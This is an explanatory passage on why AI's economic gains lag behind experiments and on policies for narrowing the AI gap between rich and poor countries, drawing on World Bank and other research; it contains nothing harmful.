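One reason AI has produced smaller gains in the economy than in experiments is that firms take time to adopt it and reorganise around it. According to 冯, Furman divides firms into three groups: some are less productive for now because they have hired people to work out how to use AI, most have not used it on a large scale, and perhaps 10% already gain a lot. Economists call a dip in productivity before a rise a J-curve. If 10% of firms gained 10% and another 10% lost 5%, the average gain would be only 0.5%. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the research, also attributes the difference between experiments and the economy to slow reorganisation and uneven adoption. Rich countries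 have more firms that started early, so the gap between rich and poor countries could widen later even if AI stopped improving. But firms that start later may avoid some of the costly experiments.

GDP also leaves out much of what people get from AI. If a farmer gets free advice from a chatbot, GDP changes only if the harvest changes and statisticians record it. People in poorer countries use AI more for coursework and probably rely more on free accounts, so official data may miss a larger share of their benefit. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) notes that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it counts the huge spending on equipment, and understate its wider effects on productivity. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) points out that US statistics have no category for AI, so economists have to infer its effect from other categories.

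It is also hard to separate the effects of AI from those of whatever made a place rich. The American economic lead over Europe was growing for decades before ChatGPT, and economists link it partly to better use of computers, which may also help American firms use AI. Other events can look like effects of AI. The 2022 jump in European energy prices hurt heavy industry most. Heavy industry uses little AI, so industries that use more would have grown faster even if AI had no effect. Sudden changes in access, such as the arrival of DeepSeek's chatbot in China, would allow a better test, because schools, firms and infrastructure hardly change within a few months.

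## Policies for narrowing the gap

Governments, development banks and AI companies are trying to spread AI use. Most of them report how many people their programmes reached, but few measure whether those people then produced or earned more.

### Electricity, internet and phones

Differences in internet access account for a little over half of the relative gap in AI use between the Global North and South, but building more mobile networks would reach few of the people who are offline. The World Bank estimates that 3.4 billion people lack mobile internet access and that only about 300 million of them live outside network coverage. Cost is one reason the other 3.1 billion are offline. A typical smartphone costs about 60% of a month's income in low-income countries, compared with 4% in high-income countries.

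Governments can make phones cheaper by cutting taxes on them. After Kenya removed its 16% value added tax on handsets, purchases rose by more than 200%. The tax cut probably explains only part of that rise, because it would lower prices by only about 14%, which would rarely triple sales, and mobile phones were already spreading quickly across Africa. Letting people pay in instalments may help more. By one estimate, such financing is worth 3.4% to 6% of yearly income to the average user in developing countries, though none of that value depends on AI.

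Electricity is harder to fix because many state-owned utilities must sell power to rural households below cost, and governments often reimburse them late. Each extra unit they sell adds to their losses, so they ration supply. Extending the grid to more villages does little for AI use if the power is off for much of the day.

### Price

AI companies have done more than governments to lower the price of chatbots. In November 2025, OpenAI began offering Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go, a plan that normally costs 399 rupees (about $4.50) a month. OpenAI's managing director for India later said, without giving figures, that weekly ChatGPT users there had doubled since January 2026. Use was also growing in countries without the offer. The World Bank warns that free access can help a provider collect data, tie customers to its product and charge them later.

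Open models offer more lasting protection because a developer cannot take back a model that others have copied. But the open share of notable new models fell from 56% in 2020 to about 40% in 2025, and Meta, long a leading source of open models, kept its recent Muse Spark model closed. The quality of the best open model matters more than the share, since a country needs only one good model, though running it still takes expensive hardware.

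### Language

Collecting language data can be cheap. In Malawi, a World Bank data programme and a national research network signed 15 agreements with media houses and government agencies. The amount of high-quality Chichewa audio available to researchers grew from about 35 hours to more than 10,000. The recordings cost an estimated less than $10 an hour, or less than about $100,000 in total.

Building a model costs much more than the Malawian recordings did. Even adapting an existing model for Latam-GPT took nearly 200 professionals from 15 countries. The Indian company Sarvam AI received more than 4,000 advanced Nvidia chips for six months from a government programme and trained two models from scratch. At a rough market rate of $2 per chip per hour, using those chips would cost about $35 million, or about 350 times as much as the recordings.

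Misra, Zamir and colleagues estimate that removing the language barrier would add only about two percentage points to the AI user share in countries with low-resource languages. No one has shown that a nationally built model raises use by even that much. For languages with a lot of text online, such as Japanese, ordinary progress by the largest AI companies has already closed much of the gap. Public money is probably better spent on languages such as Chichewa, which those companies have little commercial reason to support.

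### Skills and management

Firms in the six developing countries the World Bank studied most often gave lack of knowledge as their reason for not using AI, followed by cost. Governments have responded with courses. More than 1.3 million Indian officials have completed AI-related courses on a government platform, and more than 78,000 vocational students in Kenya have attended AI bootcamps. These figures do not measure whether the training changed what people did.

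Short courses also cannot make up for poor schooling. In sub-Saharan Africa, 89% of ten-year-olds cannot read and understand a simple text. Voice tools can help people who do not read, but users still need to judge the advice they get, as the experiment with Kenyan business owners suggests.

The evidence for helping firms is better. The table includes programmes for firms, and one for farmers, with measured effects on business results or income.

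| Programme | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops on how other firms use AI, for more than 500 start-ups | Revenue 1.9 times as high | The firms had already joined a programme for growing businesses |
| AI Klub, Czechia (training and peer learning) | AI adoption up 26%, with larger gains in sales and profits | The comparison firms did not complete the programme |
| EU Horizon 2020 grants for AI-related projects | Revenue gains 30% higher than in other firms | The EU chose the winners, which were probably stronger firms |
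| AI weather forecasts for farmers in Telangana, India | Net savings of up to $560 per farmer | This is the largest figure; other farmers spent more instead |

Tax cuts on phones, free subscriptions, language data and mass courses can raise AI use, but there is no comparable evidence that they raise income through AI. The evidence on the programmes in the table comes closer to showing an effect on income, but the start-up result comes from a small, ambitious group, and the Czech and EU results may partly reflect which firms took part.

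### Public services as first users

Governments can create demand for local AI tools by buying them for schools, clinics and courts. The World Bank suggests committing in advance to buy products that work, as governments have done with vaccines. It also recommends payment by results and smaller contracts that start-ups can bid for.

Some of the gains are large for a single task but small relative to the whole economy. In Brazil, software that reads court documents cut the time needed to decide whether a case qualifies for appeal to the Supreme Federal Court from 40 minutes to five seconds. An AI assistant at Singapore's tax authority saved taxpayers nearly 12,000 hours in 2024, or about seven seconds per resident.

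Other tools have done worse than the methods they were meant to replace. In Bangladesh, a system that used mobile phone data to find poor households was less accurate than traditional methods. A family that such a system misses can lose its cash payment, so governments need to test tools locally before relying on them.

High-income countries signed about 80% of the nearly 14,000 government contracts for behind-the-scenes AI systems that the World Bank analysed, while 19 low-income countries signed 338 in total. The true gap may be smaller, because European contracts are easier to find in public databases.

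### Shared computing

Governments subsidise the computing power that companies need to build AI products. Singapore gives smaller firms vouchers for cloud services, and several Chinese cities offer AI start-ups vouchers worth $140,000 to $280,000. India provides chips at reduced prices. Smaller countries could share regional data centres or adopt common data rules to attract private investors.

These programmes help developers more than ordinary users, since a shopkeeper can ask a chatbot for advice without a local data centre. The choice of programme matters when money is short. At about $5 a student, $280,000 would pay for 56,000 students to use Rori, the text-message mathematics tutor tested in Ghana. The World Bank also warns that data centres may go largely unused in countries without engineers, start-ups and affordable electricity.

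### Adopt, adapt, advance

The World Bank advises developing countries to adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local conditions and, in a few cases, later advance the technology by building frontier models. The Bank does not treat these as strict stages, because adapting a tool to a local language can increase adoption. It expects adaptation to bring the largest benefits.

The case for adapting imported tools is that they often fail in new settings. In Nigeria, one medical tool recommended too many laboratory tests because it had been trained on practice in rich countries. A British model for identifying COVID-19 patients was much less accurate on data from Vietnam, where patients were different.

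The World Bank's preferred form of adaptation is small AI, a term that covers small models that run on a phone, models built for a single task, and large models that people reach by text message or an ordinary call. The Bank's *Small AI, Big Impact* (2026) argues that such tools suit places with limited infrastructure and skills, and notes that low-income countries account for less than 1% of ChatGPT use. At the launch of the Bank's main report, its chief economist, Indermit Gill, argued that developing economies can benefit without large models or big data centres (Asharq Al-Awsat, *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance*, 2026).

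The strongest evidence for small AI comes from the tutoring trial in Ghana, where students gained roughly a year of learning. Results for many other tools are less complete. An Indian app that listens to coughs flagged nine in ten people who had tuberculosis, but the World Bank does not report how many healthy people it flagged. Small models are weaker at complex tasks. Companies may also never earn back the cost of tools for people who can't pay, so many of these tools will need public money.

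Small AI also does little for large firms, where the gap with the United States is widest. A factory in Mexico or a bank in Nigeria needs AI connected to its own records and systems, and a text-message adviser won't provide that.

### The case for national models

Supporters of national models and computing worry that foreign companies or governments could cut off access. This has already happened in part, since OpenAI does not operate in several countries. Open models lower the risk, but they go out of date, which matters most in fraud detection and cyberdefence, where attackers may have the newest tools. Countries can also gain skills by building their own technology. After decades of assembling and manufacturing chips, Malaysia got its first locally designed 7-nanometre chip in 2025, from the company SkyeChip.

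The best argument against seeking national control of AI is that it is very hard to achieve. Sarvam trained its models in India, but on American-designed chips. Five large American companies expect to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which no developing country could match. The WTO's projections also suggest that using AI matters much more to a poor country's income than producing it.

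Storing data at home may not be safer than storing it abroad. In the first days of Russia's invasion, Ukraine moved essential government data to cloud providers abroad. Iranian drones damaged large cloud facilities in the Gulf in March 2026. Estonia keeps a backup of its government data in Luxembourg under an agreement that keeps it under Estonia's legal control.

The World Bank recommends running open models on shared regional computers. For most poor countries, the danger of depending on foreign suppliers is a good reason to keep copies of open models, control their own data and write contracts that let them change suppliers, but a weaker reason to train a model from scratch. India can afford to train its own models, and its developers may learn skills by doing so that they would not learn from using imported ones.

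### South Korea and Japan

South Korea and Japan had among the fastest-growing AI user shares in Microsoft's figures, but policy probably explains only a small part of either increase. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the share rose from about 25.9% to 37.1% in South Korea and from about 16.8% to 22.5% in Japan.

Models have improved greatly in Japanese and Korean. Their accuracy on Japanese professional exams rose from about 51% to over 90% over successive generations. Microsoft reports that ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after the release of GPT-5, which was much better at Korean. However, GPT-4o had already scored about 80% in Japanese on a standard knowledge test in August 2024, well before AI use in Japan grew fastest in early 2026.

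English-speaking countries are a rough comparison for Japan, because their users gained nothing from AI models' improved Japanese. In the first quarter of 2026, the user share rose by 3.4 percentage points in Japan, 3.3 in the United Kingdom and 3.8 in Ireland. Japan stands out only in relative terms, with growth of about 18% against 8% in the United Kingdom. South Korea's increase of 6.4 points stands out on both measures.

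If South Korea's user share had grown at the world's rate since the first half of 2025, it would have reached about 30.5%. At Japan's rate, it would have reached 34.7%. If better models helped both countries equally, about 2.4 points of South Korea's 11.2-point rise would be due to its differences from Japan, including policy. This estimate is rough because Japan also had new national policies, and Koreans may have liked some features, such as image generation, more than Japanese users did.

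School policy is unlikely to explain the growth in South Korea's AI use. The country introduced AI textbooks in March 2025, but parliament withdrew their status as official textbooks that August, just before use grew fastest. The government also gave small firms data vouchers and helped to finance AI products that were nearly ready for market, which would affect producers more than the general public. Earlier policies that built fast internet and a well-educated workforce may have mattered more, but they took decades, and a poorer country could not copy them in a year.

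### Regions inside rich countries

Nearly everyone in a rich country already has access to a chatbot, so cheaper access would do little for lagging regions there. Differences in jobs, age and trust probably account for much of the gap in AI use between American cities and rural areas. Policies for lagging regions mostly offer training, support firms, or invest in a chosen location.

Training can help people without helping the region, because those who gain skills may move to a city. According to the World Bank, American workers who learned skills they could use in many jobs earned significantly more than those who trained for occupations that rely heavily on AI. Employers pay for much mid-career training, which puts people in areas with few large employers at a disadvantage.

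Earlier support for firms has a mixed record. Criscuolo, Martin, Overman and Van Reenen studied British investment subsidies, which varied by area. Where the maximum subsidy rose by ten percentage points, manufacturing employment rose by about 10%. All the extra jobs were in small firms, and productivity did not rise. A similar subsidy for AI might therefore work best if large companies could not claim it, but even then it might raise employment more than income per worker.

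Becker, Egger and von Ehrlich found that only about 30% of the European regions receiving EU funds for poorer areas had faster growth in income per person as a result, and these were the regions with enough skilled workers and good enough institutions. If AI subsidies follow the same pattern, they could widen gaps among poorer regions.

The Tennessee Valley Authority, which built dams and brought electricity to a poor part of the American South from the 1930s, is an encouraging example. Kline and Moretti found that the region's gains in farm employment disappeared after the federal subsidies ended, while manufacturing employment kept growing for decades. But the benefits of having more factories close together came at the expense of other parts of the country. Much of a region's gain from a new AI cluster could likewise be offset by losses elsewhere.

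It is too early to judge recent programmes by their effect on incomes. Britain has chosen several AI Growth Zones, where data centres get faster planning permission and help with power. American evidence suggests that data centres bring few permanent jobs, particularly to rural areas. In 2022 the US Congress authorised $10 billion over five years for regional technology hubs, but by mid-2024 the government had awarded only about $500 million. Letting successful cities build more homes is a different approach, which would help people move to where the gains are.

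### Taxing and sharing the gains

Tax systems can affect whether companies use AI to help workers or replace them. Businesses in the United States pay less than 5% tax on automation equipment or software, while over the past four decades they have paid an average of about 25% in payroll and income taxes for workers doing the same tasks. The World Bank advises developing countries to avoid such differences, since millions of people there join the workforce each year. Equal taxes would remove a reason to replace workers who are just as productive, but would not distribute the profits from AI more widely.

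Poor countries cannot count on transfers from richer ones, so their main option is to tax foreign AI companies on what they earn locally. Such a tax would raise little for now. If fees to foreign providers equal 0.1% of a country's output, a 10% tax on those fees would raise 0.01% of output, or $1 million in a $10 billion economy. The companies might also pass the tax on to users, and the United States has threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology firms.

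Taxes paid in the country where users live would also do nothing for people in other countries who help build AI. In 2023, some Kenyans who labelled training data for leading models earned $1.32 to $2.00 an hour, compared with a minimum wage of about $1.20.

### International proposals and money

International bodies have issued statements far more often than they have provided funding. On 1 July 2026, a UN panel warned that the rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality and proposed a shared framework for responsible development (Irish Examiner, *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns*, 2026). The panel can advise governments but has no money to distribute. The African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have agreed common approaches to data, which may attract investment in data centres but do not fund them.

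More than 80 countries had published national AI strategies by June 2026, but Rwanda was the only one of the 25 low-income countries to have done so. A strategy does not necessarily come with funding, and India's is unusual in providing both chips and money.

The World Bank has gone further than most international bodies by supporting small AI projects and helping companies test them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed a global fund for AI of up to $3 billion, or about 44 cents for each of the 6.8 billion people in low- and middle-income countries. The five American companies expect to spend $3 billion on AI infrastructure every day and a half.
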